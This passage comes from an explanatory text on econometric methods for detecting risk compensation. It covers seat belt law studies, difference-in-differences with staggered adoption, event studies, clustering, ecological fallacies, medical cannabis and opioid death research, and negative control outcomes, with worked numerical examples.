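A complete offset would have raised non-occupant deaths by more than a quarter in Hawaii, which a study might detect, but by only 1.5% in Idaho. Distinguishing a 1.5% rise from chance takes about 34,000 deaths in each of the two periods, far more than Idaho would have. In Maine the protective effect is zero, so the offset share, which is calculated by dividing by that effect, is undefined. A study that found no change in pedestrian deaths after Maine's law would not be evidence against risk compensation.

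Averaging over many states doesn't remove this problem. If half the laws in a study had no effect on belt use, the average change in pedestrian deaths would be about half as large as in the states where people responded to the law. Earlier studies that recorded only whether a state had a law could not correct for this. Cohen and Einav improved on them by using observed belt use.

Instrumental variables need the same check. Suppose a law raises belt use by only one percentage point and deaths happen to fall by 3% that year. Dividing one by the other gives a 3% fall in deaths for each point of belt use, about eight times the effect that Cohen and Einav's figures imply. Researchers test for such weak instruments with an F statistic, which compares the instrument's effect on use with random variation, and they usually want it to exceed 10. Anderson and colleagues report values between 21 and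 56 for belt laws, well above that threshold.

### Whether rising deaths prompted the belt laws

Using laws as instruments also requires that their dates were unrelated to deaths. Cohen and Einav argued that the dates depended on politics. Opponents objected to the laws on grounds of individual rights and feared that police would use them to harass black drivers, and supporters had to wait for a legislative session with room on the agenda. Cohen and Einav also tested whether trends in deaths predicted when a state passed its law, and found no significant relationship.

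Cohen and Einav drew further support from a federal history of belt legislation, which they found didn't mention high death rates as an influence. This is weak evidence because the history, NHTSA's *Six Jurisdictions Upgrade to Primary Seat Belt Laws in Six Different Ways* (1998), covers only places that upgraded to primary enforcement in the 1990s, while most of the laws in their data were first-time laws from the 1980s. Death rates also came up in the six debates. Police officers spoke about how the change would lower them, and NHTSA supplied statistics in some places. Legislators can use such figures to argue for a bill even when a local rise in deaths didn't prompt it, but the history doesn't settle whether rising deaths led to the laws.

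The origin of the earlier laws is better evidence. TRB's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*, a history from the American Transportation Research Board, covers 1984 to 1987, when 31 states enacted belt laws. After New York passed its law, Traffic Safety Now, a lobbying organisation funded by the car industry, was the main force behind nearly all the others. Manufacturers would escape a requirement to install automatic restraints if belt laws covered two-thirds of the American population. The lobbyists therefore had much more reason to choose states by population than by whether their roads had recently become deadlier.

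Anderson and colleagues also examined the years before primary laws came into force. Occupant and non-occupant deaths in the adopting states were both flat relative to other states, whereas they should have been climbing if rising deaths had prompted the laws. States adopted the laws at different dates, which complicates such comparisons, but a method designed for staggered adoption gave similar results for primary laws. Cohen and Einav's claim about timing therefore holds up fairly well, although one of their arguments for it fails.

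It is harder to show that the laws affected deaths only by increasing belt use. A state might launch a general safety campaign along with its law, as Cohen and Einav acknowledged, and police who can stop a car for a missing belt may also catch more drunk drivers. Both would save pedestrians, which could hide any increase in pedestrian deaths caused by belted drivers taking more risk.

### Other state policies

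Belt laws had an unusual history, and researchers can't assume that other safety measures were adopted for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Unnatural Experiments*, Besley and Case (2000) treat state policy as purposeful action that responds to economic and political conditions within the state. If they are right, researchers need to identify and control for the forces that led to a policy change. Their example is workers' compensation, the insurance that pays people injured at work. A state might raise benefits because injuries had become more common, and a researcher could then wrongly attribute the earlier rise in injuries to workers taking less care because they were better insured.

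Besley and Case compared two ways of estimating the effects of such policies. One measures the change in a group affected by the policy against the change in a control group, and the other uses political variables as instruments. *Can Policy Changes Be Treated as Natural Experiments* applies the second method to cigarette and beer taxes, using the timing of state legislative elections as the instrument. The timing of elections can influence when politicians raise taxes, but it gives smokers no obvious reason to buy fewer cigarettes. For both products, accounting for politics changed the estimates substantially.

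*Modern US Workers' Compensation and Work-Related Injury* (Huet-Vaughn and Benzarti, 2020) examined decades of state workers' compensation reforms in nine categories, comparing outcomes before and after each reform. It found no evidence of moral hazard.

### Telling moral hazard from selection

Insurers face the same problem with individual drivers. If drivers with more insurance cover have more accidents, the cover may have made them careless (moral hazard), or drivers who expected accidents may have bought more cover (selection). Chiappori and Salanie (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, proposed a simple first test. It checks whether, among drivers who look alike to the insurer, for instance in age and type of car, those with more cover have more accidents. In French data they did not.

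A positive relationship between cover and accidents would have been consistent with both moral hazard and selection. Finding no relationship is evidence against both, but the two effects can also cancel each other out. Suppose cautious people buy more cover and would have 20% fewer accidents than other drivers if everyone had the same cover. If the extra cover then raises their accidents by 25%, their rate becomes 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00 times that of other drivers. A comparison at a single point in time would show no difference, even though the extra cover had made these drivers considerably less careful.

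Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, followed car insurance claims over time. Many car insurers raise a driver's premium after a claim, and under most such schemes the next claim will cost the driver even more. A driver who responds to incentives should therefore take more care after a claim, which makes another one less likely. Selection produces the opposite pattern across drivers, because those with past claims are worse drivers on average and will have more claims in future.

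The dates of the claims help separate the two. If each driver's risk is constant through the year, a claim is equally likely in any month, even if some drivers are worse than others. But if drivers become more careful after a claim, those with exactly one claim in the year will tend to have had it early, because an early claim leaves more months in which the extra care can prevent a second. Abbring and colleagues found no evidence of moral hazard in French car insurance.

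Following the same drivers from their old cars to their new ones would also help with the airbag study by Peterson and his colleagues, but the researcher would have to leave out any crash that wrecked the old car and led the driver to buy the new one. Counting those crashes would inflate the earlier accident rate, just as the chance spike to 130 did for the town, and could hide a real decline in how carefully people drove.

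## Comparing places before and after adoption

Researchers compare the change in outcomes in a town that adopts a safety measure with the change in neighbouring towns that don't. The neighbouring towns go through the same recessions and other shared changes, so researchers use them to estimate what would have happened without the measure. This method is called **difference-in-differences**. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace it to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and call it the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences.

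### Two towns and two years

The simplest version needs four numbers:

effect = (adopter after − adopter before) − (non-adopter after − non-adopter before)

Suppose the town with the new restraint has a smaller neighbour without it.

| Serious injuries | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with the restraint | 100 | 75 | −25 |
| Neighbour without it | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Difference | | | −15 |

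If injuries in the town had followed its neighbour's trend, there would have been 90, as in the earlier recession example. So r is again 17% and the offset share is again 58%. The method doesn't estimate e. The same comparison for pedestrians estimates m, the multiplier for changed behaviour.

The calculation relies on **parallel trends**, the assumption that injuries in the two towns would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted the restraint. One town can be more dangerous than the other, because a permanent difference cancels out in the subtraction. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because they can't observe how many injuries the adopting town would have had without the restraint.

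Whether the assumption is plausible depends on why the town acted. Acting because the roads have always been bad doesn't violate it, but acting after a chance spike in injuries probably does, because the town's injuries will then fall anyway while its neighbour's stay level. The neighbour must also be unaffected by the measure. If publicity about the restraint persuades people there to buy it too, injuries fall in both towns, the difference shrinks, and the researcher mistakes this for an offset caused by riskier behaviour.

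"Changing alike" can also mean changing by the same number or by the same percentage. The neighbour's injuries fell by 10, or 20%. If the town's injuries would also have fallen by 20% without the restraint, it would have had 80 injuries, not 90. Then r is only 6%, and the offset share rises from 58% to 84%. As Baker and colleagues point out, parallel trends in rates don't guarantee parallel trends in logarithms, which measure proportional change. Researchers have to decide which assumption is more believable.

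Researchers also have to decide whether they want the effect for the average person or the average place. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which some states extended to more adults in 2014. Between 2013 and 2014, deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 3.7 in counties of the states that expanded it and by 6.3 in counties of states that didn't, an effect of −2.6. That calculation weights each county by its population, so it gives the effect for the average adult. Counting every county equally gives an effect of +0.1 for the average county. California has 5% of the counties in the expanding states but 28% of the adults, so it has far more influence on the weighted figure. Neither effect is statistically different from zero at the usual 95% level.

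### Many places and many years

With more data, researchers usually fit a regression:

harm in place s and year t = place effect + year effect + β × (1 if the measure is in force, otherwise 0) + error

The place effect captures permanent differences between places, and the year effect captures changes that all places share. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of the measure. With two places and two years, it equals the difference calculated by hand. Cohen and Einav used this kind of regression to compare each state with itself over time.

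Researchers often add control variables, such as unemployment, to make parallel trends more plausible. This backfires when the safety measure changes the control. If seat belts lead people to drive faster, a regression that controls for average speed will remove part of the response it is meant to detect. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026) gives a less obvious example from the Medicaid data, where one control, the share of women among a county's adults, partly reflects mortality itself because deaths among men raise it, though the effect there was very small.

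### Adding a third comparison

Parallel trends fail if something else happens in the adopting state at the same time. A **triple difference** deals with this by calculating a difference-in-differences for two groups in the same places and subtracting one from the other, which cancels out whatever affected both groups equally.

For offsets, the choice of the second group decides what the answer means. Suppose a belt law cuts deaths among car occupants by 20%, drivers respond by becoming 10% more dangerous, and a mild winter in that state cuts all road deaths by 10%. Relative to other states, deaths change by these factors:

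| Group | Belts | Riskier driving | Mild winter | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Pedestrians hit by cars | 1 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Pedestrians hit by buses | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A simple difference-in-differences on pedestrians hit by cars shows a fall of 1% and no sign of an offset, because the effect of the winter hid it. Comparing occupants with those pedestrians removes the effect of the winter, but also that of riskier driving, which harmed both groups. In proportional terms, the comparison is a division, 0.79/0.99 = 0.80, which gives a fall of 20%. This is the protective effect, and a researcher who mistook it for r would conclude that nobody had changed their behaviour.

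To find the offset, the researcher needs a comparison group that went through the same winter but had no contact with the newly belted drivers. Pedestrians hit by buses are one candidate, and using them gives the correct multiplier, 0.99/0.90 = 1.10. In practice, buses kill few people, so the estimate would be very noisy.

### How different adoption dates can create a false offset

American states passed their seat belt laws over more than a decade. When places adopt at different dates, the regression above can give badly wrong estimates, even if trends are parallel.

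Suppose two states start with the same level of harm and adopt a measure that works better over time, perhaps because more people get into the habit of using it. In the first state, harm is 2 below its starting level one year after adoption and 5 below after two years. The second state adopts the measure a year later than the first, and its harm also falls by 2 in the year after adoption.

| Harm | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
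|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (acts in year 1) | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Late adopter (acts in year 2) | 20 | 20 | 18 |

Between years 0 and 1, the late adopter is a sound control, and the effect is −2 − 0 = −2. Between years 1 and 2, only the late adopter's policy changes, so the regression uses the early adopter as the control. But the measure is still reducing harm in the early adopter, by 3 that year. The calculation becomes −2 − (−3) = +1, so the measure appears to increase harm even though it works in both states.

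The regression coefficient is −0.5, the average of the two comparisons. The true effects in the three state-years with the measure were −2, −5 and −2, which average −3. A researcher with a correct engineering estimate of 3 would calculate an offset share of 83%, even though nobody took extra risk. If the early adopter's harm had fallen by 7 in the second year instead of 5, the coefficient would have been +0.5, and a more effective measure would have appeared harmful.

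The same fault can hide a real offset. Suppose harm falls by 5 in each state's first year with the measure, but rises by 2 in the early adopter's second year as drivers get used to the protection. The second comparison is then −5 − 2 = −7, and the coefficient is −6. That is larger than the effect in any year, because the early adopter's growing offset makes the late adopter's fall in harm look bigger than it was. If the full effect arrives at once and stays constant, there is no distortion.

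In 2021 the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of two-group comparisons like these, including the ones that use earlier adopters as controls. Two remedies published the same year avoid those comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters in each year:

effect for places adopting in year g, measured in year t = (their change from year g − 1 to year t) − (the change over the same years in places that had not adopted by year t)

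The researcher then averages these effects using weights chosen in advance, such as weights proportional to population. Sun and Abraham's method fits a regression with a separate coefficient for each group of adopters and each year since adoption, using places that never adopted as the controls, and then averages the coefficients. In the two-state example, only the early adopter's first-year effect of −2 can be estimated, because both states have the measure by year 2. The ordinary regression does not show that the data are insufficient to estimate the other effects.

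In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) used AI agents to help re-run 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching from the ordinary regression to Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach reversed the sign of the estimate in 14.9% of comparisons, but much of that was noise. Only 3.9% had both a reversed sign and a statistically significant difference between the two estimates. The newer method's standard errors were 40% larger on average.

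This is reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a measure helps or harms, but less so for someone measuring an offset, who also needs the size of the effect. In the two-state example, −0.5 and −3 have the same sign but very different sizes. Hull also found a correlation of around 90% between the two kinds of estimate, but any one study can still have a sizeable error. The extra uncertainty matters too, because a wider interval around zero is compatible with a larger offset.

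### Event studies and the years before adoption

An **event study** estimates a separate effect for each year before and after adoption, usually relative to the last year before it. Researchers plot these estimates in order. The estimates after adoption can show whether a benefit grows, or shrinks as people get used to the protection. The estimates before adoption should be close to zero, since the measure can't yet have had an effect, and many researchers take a flat line there as evidence of parallel trends.

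That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the assumption concerns what would have happened after adoption and the plot shows only what happened before. A line can also look flat only because the data are too noisy to show a slope. In the Medicaid example, none of the estimates for the years before the expansion differed significantly from zero. But Baker and colleagues note that those estimates averaged about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, larger than all but one of the estimates for the years after the expansion.

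Relying on such a test can even make an error worse, as Jonathan Roth showed in 2022. Suppose a measure has no effect, but harm in the adopting states is already rising by 3 a year relative to other states. The figures for the two years before adoption and the year of adoption should be 97, 100 and 103. If chance lowers the middle figure to 98, the earlier rise is only 1, which passes the test, but the rise on adoption is 5. The measure then appears to increase harm by 5, instead of the 3 that the trend alone would have produced.

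In 2023, Rambachan and Roth proposed a better use of the earlier years. The researcher assumes that trends diverged by no more than some limit, such as the largest yearly divergence before adoption, rather than that they were exactly parallel. For Medicaid that divergence was about 4 deaths per 100,000, so the estimate of −2.6 becomes a range from −6.6 to 1.4. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between −11.1 and 5.1, which includes both a large benefit and considerable harm.

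Claims of no offset need the same treatment. Suppose a study finds no change in pedestrian deaths after a belt law, but in one earlier year the adopting states had diverged from the others by 4%. The law could then have raised these deaths by 4%, even before allowing for sampling error. With a protective effect of 9%, the offset share would be 0.4.

The limit is hard to set when few places adopt at the same time. *Cohort-Anchored HonestDiD* (2025) applies such limits to American counties that opened community health centres in different years. Only two counties opened theirs in 1965, and the trend in their estimated mortality before opening shifted by as much as 85 deaths per 100,000 from one year to the next. A limit based on noise of that size would permit almost any conclusion. Seat belt laws have the same problem, since in some years only one state adopted a particular kind of law.

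### Clustering and simultaneous policies

The 765 observations in the belt-law data for 1983 to 1997 contain much less information than 765 independent observations would. If a state has more deaths in one year than the regression predicts, it will probably have more the next year too, and its belt law will still be in force.

Researchers therefore **cluster** standard errors by state, which allows for any pattern of correlation among a state's years. Cohen and Einav had not done this. When Anderson and colleagues did, the standard error for the effect of secondary laws on occupant deaths doubled. The estimate didn't change, but it was now significant only at the 10% level instead of the 1% level.

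Even clustered standard errors can be unreliable when a few places dominate the data. Hull left out analyses with fewer than ten effective clusters, or in which one cluster had more than a quarter of the influence, because such estimates tend to be unstable. Economists also disagree about which level to cluster at. Baker and colleagues clustered the Medicaid data by county although states made the decisions, a choice they acknowledge is controversial.

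Before-and-after comparisons can mislead if states change several policies at once. If a state raises its speed limit in the same year it adopts a belt law, pedestrian deaths will probably rise, and researchers could wrongly attribute the increase to belted drivers taking more risk. Anderson and colleagues control for speed limits, the legal blood-alcohol limit and the drinking age, but have no measure of how actively the police enforced traffic law. The problem is common in other fields too. For example, states that widened access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, often changed other drug laws around the same time. Control variables can separate the effects of two policies only if enough states adopted one without the other.

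### Belt laws up to 2019

Anderson and colleagues' study (*Journal of Applied Econometrics*, 2024) added 22 years of data to Cohen and Einav's. In those years, 21 states upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement. The table shows the study's estimates for deaths per mile among car occupants, as percentages of the average before the law.

| Type of law | Ordinary regression, 1983–1997 | Ordinary regression, 1983–2019 | Sun and Abraham's method, 1983–2019 |
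|---|---|---|---|
| First law, primary enforcement | −5% | −9% | −7% |
| First law, secondary enforcement | −3% | −4% | −1% |
| Upgrade from secondary to primary | −0.5% | −1% | +2% |

The benefit of starting with primary enforcement is significant in all three columns. In an event study that combined first laws and upgrades, primary enforcement cut occupant deaths by about 5% in the first year and nearly 9% after four or more years. A growing effect like this distorts the ordinary regression, so it is encouraging that Sun and Abraham's method gave a similar result. The growing effect also counts against the idea that drivers gradually offset the benefit by taking more risk, unless rising belt use more than made up for that risk.

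Nearly every state eventually passed some kind of seat belt law, so few states can serve as clean controls. To study primary laws, Anderson and colleagues used states that had never started with primary enforcement as controls, but most of those had secondary laws. When they restricted the data to years in which some states had no law at all, the benefit was only 4% to 5% and at best marginally significant.

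The flat trends before primary laws are also mostly evidence about upgrades rather than first laws. Of the 35 jurisdictions with primary enforcement by 2019, 27 had upgraded to it and only eight had started with it. Because the data begin in 1983, they cover a single year before New York's law, and Oregon is the only one of the eight with more than three earlier years.

The estimated effect of secondary laws depends on the statistical method, and so does the offset calculated from it. If belt use rose 11 points after these laws, from 31% to 42%, and a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45%, occupant deaths should have fallen by nearly 6% with no change in driving. The 4% fall estimated by ordinary regression would then mean that about a third of the benefit was offset, while the 1% fall estimated by Sun and Abraham's method would mean about three-quarters, even though drivers' behavior was the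 same in both cases. The newer estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −5% to +2%, which is consistent with anything from a small offset to more than a complete one.

### What the non-occupant deaths allow

Anderson and colleagues describe all their main results for pedestrians, cyclists and other non-occupants as null. For first laws with primary enforcement, the ordinary regression up to 2019 gives a fall of about 4% in non-occupant deaths, with a 95% interval from roughly −21% to +13%. On the same assumptions as before, the 22-point rise in belt use after these laws would cut occupant deaths by 11.5% if nobody drove differently, and riskier driving that cancelled this whole benefit would raise non-occupant deaths by 13%. The interval therefore just about includes a complete offset.

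The choice of scale also matters. Before their laws took effect, states that started with primary enforcement had about 4.6 non-occupant deaths per billion miles, compared with 3.5 in states that started with secondary enforcement. If death rates then halved everywhere for unrelated reasons, they would fall by 2.3 in the first group and 1.75 in the second. A regression on the rates would then show a false 12% reduction from primary laws, which could hide a real increase of similar size.

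A regression on logarithms avoids this problem if deaths fell by similar proportions everywhere. The rise after primary laws came from that version, and it lost statistical significance once Anderson and colleagues added the later years. But the estimate fell only from about 10% to about 8%. A rise of 8%, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero, would mean an offset share of around 0.6.

Weighting by population matters most for upgrades. The table shows the estimated change in non-occupant deaths after a state upgraded. The percentages are approximate because the published coefficients have only one significant figure.

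| Method and period | Each state counts equally | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, 1983–1997 | +9% | +14% (significant) |
| Ordinary regression, 1983–2019 | −4% | +3% |
| Sun and Abraham's method, 1983–2019 | +21% | +9% (significant) |

Two of the three significant rises that Anderson and colleagues report are the same +14% with standard errors calculated in different ways, so there are two significant estimates out of three. The estimate for 1983 to 1997 covers six upgrades, but three of the five outside California came in the last three months of 1997, so it depends on California even more than you would expect from a count of six. Anything else that made Californian streets more dangerous for pedestrians in the mid-1990s could have produced much of the result.

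However, the weighted figures estimate what happened to the average resident, while the unweighted figures estimate what happened in the average state. They could both be right if drivers in large, crowded states responded more or had more pedestrians around them to hit, so the weighted figures shouldn't be dismissed as a failed robustness check. The unweighted figures also don't show that there was no offset, since their largest estimate is a 21% rise that is too imprecise to be significant.

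Occupant deaths can be used to check whether riskier driving is a plausible explanation. Suppose an upgrade raised belt use by 11 points, the difference between primary and secondary laws, say from 60% to 71%. If driving didn't change, occupant deaths should have fallen by about 7%. If drivers also became 14% more dangerous to everyone, occupant deaths should have risen by about 6%. In the same weighted analysis for 1983 to 1997, occupant deaths fell by about 1%, with an interval from roughly −4% to +2%. Riskier driving can therefore explain the whole 14% only if belt use rose by about twice the assumed 11 points, or if drivers became more dangerous to pedestrians than to themselves.

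The 9% rise from Sun and Abraham's method passes this check because it would imply a rise of about 2% in occupant deaths, which is within that estimate's wide interval of −9% to +5%. It would also mean an offset share of about 1.3, which is more than a complete offset. State totals are weak evidence for such a large offset because they don't record whether the drivers who hit pedestrians were the ones who had started wearing belts.

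## What group averages hide about individual behaviour

A relationship between group averages can be the reverse of the relationship among the people in those groups. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) compared American states using the 1930 census. States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, a correlation of −0.53. Yet 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3.1% of people born in the United States, so the correlation across individuals was +0.12. Immigrants tended to settle in states where native-born people were more likely to be literate.

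It would be an **ecological fallacy**, an inference about individuals from data about groups, to conclude from the state figures that immigrants read better than the native-born. The state percentages show what share of residents were foreign-born and what share were illiterate, but not what share were both.

Grouping can also exaggerate a real relationship. Robinson found that the correlation between being black and being illiterate was 0.20 across individuals, 0.77 across states and 0.95 across the nine large census divisions. Averaging over more people cancels out more of the variation between individuals and leaves mainly the differences between places.

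### Helmets and recklessness in two regions

Suppose that in region A, 20% of cyclists wear helmets, and cyclists commit 10 reckless acts, such as jumping a red light, per 100 riders. In region B, 80% wear helmets, and cyclists commit 20 reckless acts per 100 riders. Within each region, riders with and without helmets commit reckless acts at the same rate.

| Reckless acts | Region A | Region B | Both regions |
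|---|---|---|---|
| Helmeted riders | 20 by 200 riders | 160 by 800 riders | 180 by 1,000 riders |
| Bareheaded riders | 80 by 800 riders | 40 by 200 riders | 120 by 1,000 riders |
| All riders | 100 by 1,000 riders | 200 by 1,000 riders | 300 by 2,000 riders |

A researcher who has only the bottom row and the rates of helmet use might conclude that helmets make people reckless. Suppose a helmet cuts a rider's serious injuries by 40%, and injuries rise in proportion to reckless acts. Raising helmet use from 20% to 80% should then cut injuries by 26%. If the researcher attributes the doubling of reckless acts to helmets, they will calculate an offset share of 2.8, although the true share is zero.

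The same regional totals can result from very different individual behaviour, so they can't be used to tell whether helmeted riders take more risks than bareheaded ones. Helmeted riders might commit 23.3 risky acts per 100 in both regions, and bareheaded riders 6.7. Or helmeted riders might commit fewer than bareheaded riders in each region, with 5 per 100 against 11.25 in A, and 15 against 40 in B.

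A separate problem is ecological confounding, where regional averages move together for a reason unrelated to how any individual responds to a helmet. For example, heavy traffic in region B might make cyclists more reckless by tempting them to squeeze through gaps, and also persuade them to buy helmets.

Morgenstern (1995), in *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology*, distinguishes the effect of wearing a motorcycle helmet on a rider's risk from the effect of a helmet law on a state's death rate. The effect of the law also depends on how many riders obey it. A researcher who uses state data to study the law doesn't commit the ecological fallacy, which is to infer effects on individuals from group data, because the question is about states. But differences between states in traffic or in how much people ride can still confound the result.

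Individual records alone don't remove the confounding. If all 2,000 cyclists are pooled, helmeted riders commit 18 reckless acts per 100 and bareheaded riders 12, so helmeted riders still appear 50% more reckless. The difference disappears only when riders are compared within the same region. But the regional averages are much more misleading, since a straight line through them implies that helmeted riders are 3.5 times as reckless. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007) compares the bias in individual data with the bias in group data.

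Robinson's equation links the two kinds of correlation:

r_group = [r − r_within × √(1 − η_X²) × √(1 − η_Y²)] / (η_X × η_Y)

Here r is the correlation across all individuals, and r_within is the average correlation within groups. η_X² is the share of the variation in X, such as helmet use, that lies between groups, and η_Y² is the same share for Y, such as recklessness.

If no cyclist commits more than one reckless act, r is 0.084, r_within is 0, η_X is 0.6 and η_Y is 0.14. The regional correlation is therefore 0.084 / (0.6 × 0.14) = 1. With only two regions, any correlation has to be perfect. The correlation is very weak among riders but perfect between regions because so little of the variation in recklessness lies between regions.

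### Why adjusting the averages may not help

The researcher could add each region's average traffic to the regression. But Greenland and Robins argued in 1994 that adjusting for group averages may not remove the bias.

Suppose A and B have the same average traffic, but every street in A carries a medium amount, while half of B's cyclists ride on quiet streets and half on very busy ones. If cyclists commit 2 reckless acts per 100 riders on quiet streets, 10 on medium streets and 38 on very busy ones, A will have 10 per 100 and B will have 20. Traffic explains the whole difference, but adjusting for average traffic wouldn't reduce it.

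The epidemiologist Sander Greenland explained that group data are so sensitive to such errors because the researcher has to extrapolate to a distribution among individuals that nobody has observed. He advised against relying on a single regression model and recommended looking for otherwise similar regions where nearly everyone in each region has the same level of protection. If everyone in one region wears a helmet and nobody does in another, the researcher knows whether the riders who committed reckless acts in each region wore helmets.

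### Medical cannabis laws and opioid deaths

American research on medical cannabis shows how unreliable state averages can be. The researchers used the same kind of state data and regressions as the studies of seat belt laws, although they were not studying risk compensation.

Some people who take opioids for chronic pain might use cannabis instead if it were legal. *Medical cannabis laws and opioid analgesic overdose mortality in the United States* (Bachhuber, Saloner and colleagues, 2014) compared death rates from opioid painkillers in all 50 states from 1999 to 2010, adjusting for state and year effects. Rates were 24.8% lower in states with medical cannabis laws (95% confidence interval 9.5% to 37.5% lower). The difference grew from about 20% in the first year after a law to 33% in the sixth.

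Shover, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Association between medical cannabis laws and opioid overdose mortality has reversed*, repeated the analysis with the same methods and found a similar 21% reduction in death rates for the original period. When they extended the data to 2017, the laws were associated with 23% higher death rates (confidence interval 2% to 48%).

The Recovery Research Institute's *Proceed with caution*, a summary of the second study, attributes the changing results mostly to chance, although both intervals exclude zero. Shover and colleagues thought unmeasured differences between states, such as the availability of addiction treatment, probably explained both results.

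The timing of the epidemic may be one such difference. Only 13 states had medical cannabis laws by 2010, and Shover told Route Fifty (2019) that they were mostly in the West, where the opioid epidemic was slow to take hold. If deaths rise first in states without the laws, the parallel trends assumption fails even with year effects in the model, and the laws appear to save lives. The association can then weaken or reverse as the epidemic spreads and other states adopt the laws.

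Another reason for doubt is that only about 2.5% of the population used medical cannabis. If users died of overdoses at the same rate as everyone else, preventing all of their overdose deaths would cut the total by only 2.5%. For the total to fall by 21%, their death rate would have to start at more than ten times that of other people, and cannabis would have to prevent all of those deaths. Even if users were 5% of the population in states with the laws, their rate would have to start at five times that of others. People in chronic pain may well have a higher risk than average, but it isn't believable that cannabis would prevent every overdose death among users.

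Shover and colleagues also checked whether broader laws had larger effects. If cannabis replaces opioids, laws that allow recreational use should reduce deaths the most, and laws that allow only products low in THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, should reduce them the least. They found no evidence that either kind of law was associated with a change in deaths, although few states had such laws and the estimates were imprecise.

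Later studies still disagree. *Marijuana Legalization and Opioid Deaths* (Mathur and Ruhm, 2022) re-ran four earlier analyses and found that the results often depended on the years studied and the control variables used. In its own estimates, legal medical cannabis was associated with more opioid deaths, particularly where shops sold it. But *Recreational and Medical Cannabis Legalization and Opioid Prescriptions and Mortality*, which used a newer form of difference-in-differences on data from 2006 to 2020, found no association with opioid deaths overall.

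The choice of comparison states also matters. Mathur and Ruhm describe a study that reported 21% fewer opioid deaths where shops sold recreational cannabis, relative to states that had legalised it but had no shops. They calculated a reduction of only 4% relative to states where it was illegal.

The reversal shows that an offset estimated from state data can be wrong even when its confidence interval is narrow. The interval around the 2014 estimate accounted for random variation, but not for a cause that affected many of the adopting states at once. Adding more years of data can expose such an error, as it did here, but may also introduce new confounding.

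### When different people take part

A safety measure can change who does an activity as well as how they do it. Suppose a town has 600 casual cyclists, who commit 5 reckless acts per 100 riders, and 400 keen ones, who commit 20. The average is 11 per 100. A new helmet law then leads half of the casual cyclists to give up cycling. The average rises 23%, to 13.6, even though none of the remaining cyclists ride differently. The total number of reckless acts falls from 110 to 95.

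Giving up cycling is a response to the law, and researchers should count it as a change in exposure. They should not treat the higher average as evidence that helmets made people reckless.

When a safety measure attracts cautious newcomers, the group average can hide an increase in risk-taking among existing users. Suppose a town with 1,000 cyclists builds protected cycle lanes, and those cyclists go from 11 reckless acts per 100 riders to 13.75, a 25% increase. If 500 cautious people also take up cycling and commit 4 reckless acts per 100 riders, the average for all cyclists falls from 11 to 10.5.

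Averages can mislead even if everyone keeps taking part. Suppose 300 careful drivers already wear seat belts, a new law persuades 400 average drivers to wear them, and 300 reckless drivers still refuse. Both before and after the law, the careful drivers have 2 crashes per 100 drivers, the average drivers have 4, and the reckless drivers have 8.

| Crashes per 100 drivers | Before the law | After the law |
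|---|---|---|
| Drivers who wear belts | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Drivers who don't | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| All drivers | 4.6 | 4.6 |

After the seat-belt law, the crash rate rises among both belted and unbelted drivers, although nobody drives differently. This happens because the average drivers who start wearing belts crash more often than the careful drivers who already wore them, but less often than the reckless drivers who still don't. A researcher who looked only at belted drivers would see their crash rate rise by more than half and might attribute the rise to risk compensation.

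### Following individuals

Individual records let researchers see whether the people who gained protection are the ones who took more risk. *Medical cannabis authorization and opioid milligram equivalents over time* compared changes in opioid doses between pain-clinic patients with and without authorisation to use medical cannabis, and found no significant difference. This comparison gives more direct evidence than a state average of whether patients replace opioids with cannabis, but it covers only one university clinic and measures doses rather than deaths. The patients with authorisation may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their doses.

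A single survey of individuals is also limited because it compares different people with each other. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) discusses typing as an example. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, people who wear helmets may be more careful than people who don't, yet each wearer may ride a little faster with a helmet on.

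To detect whether protection leads riders to take more risk, researchers need to follow the same riders as they gain or lose it. Each rider's permanent traits then cancel out, as permanent differences between states do in a regression with state effects. These traits don't cancel out in repeated surveys of different people. Greenland noted in 2001 that even studies combining individual and group data often have problems when the mix of people in a group changes over time.

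Following the same people doesn't remove every source of error. A rider may wear a helmet only on days with heavy traffic, so a difference in how they ride could come from the traffic rather than the helmet. Everyone may also become more careful for some unrelated reason, so the researcher still needs riders whose protection didn't change for comparison. Some people will drop out of the study, and if the riders who take the most risks are the most likely to leave, the group will seem to become more careful.

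### Outcomes that should not change

Researchers can look for hidden confounding with a **negative control outcome**, an outcome that the suspected confounder would affect but that neither the safety measure nor the suspected response should. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen recommend such checks in *Negative Controls* (2010) to detect confounding and other biases in observational studies.

In 2006, Jackson and colleagues examined flu vaccination among older Americans. Vaccinated people were less likely to die during the flu season, but they were also less likely to die before it began, when the vaccine could have had little effect. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from healthier people being more likely to get vaccinated.

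The researcher could count collisions between two cars in regions A and B. Cyclists' helmets shouldn't affect these collisions, but heavy traffic would. If they are also much more common in B, the difference in reckless cycling probably has a cause other than helmets. For a seat belt law, the negative control can be pedestrians hit by buses, as in the triple difference.

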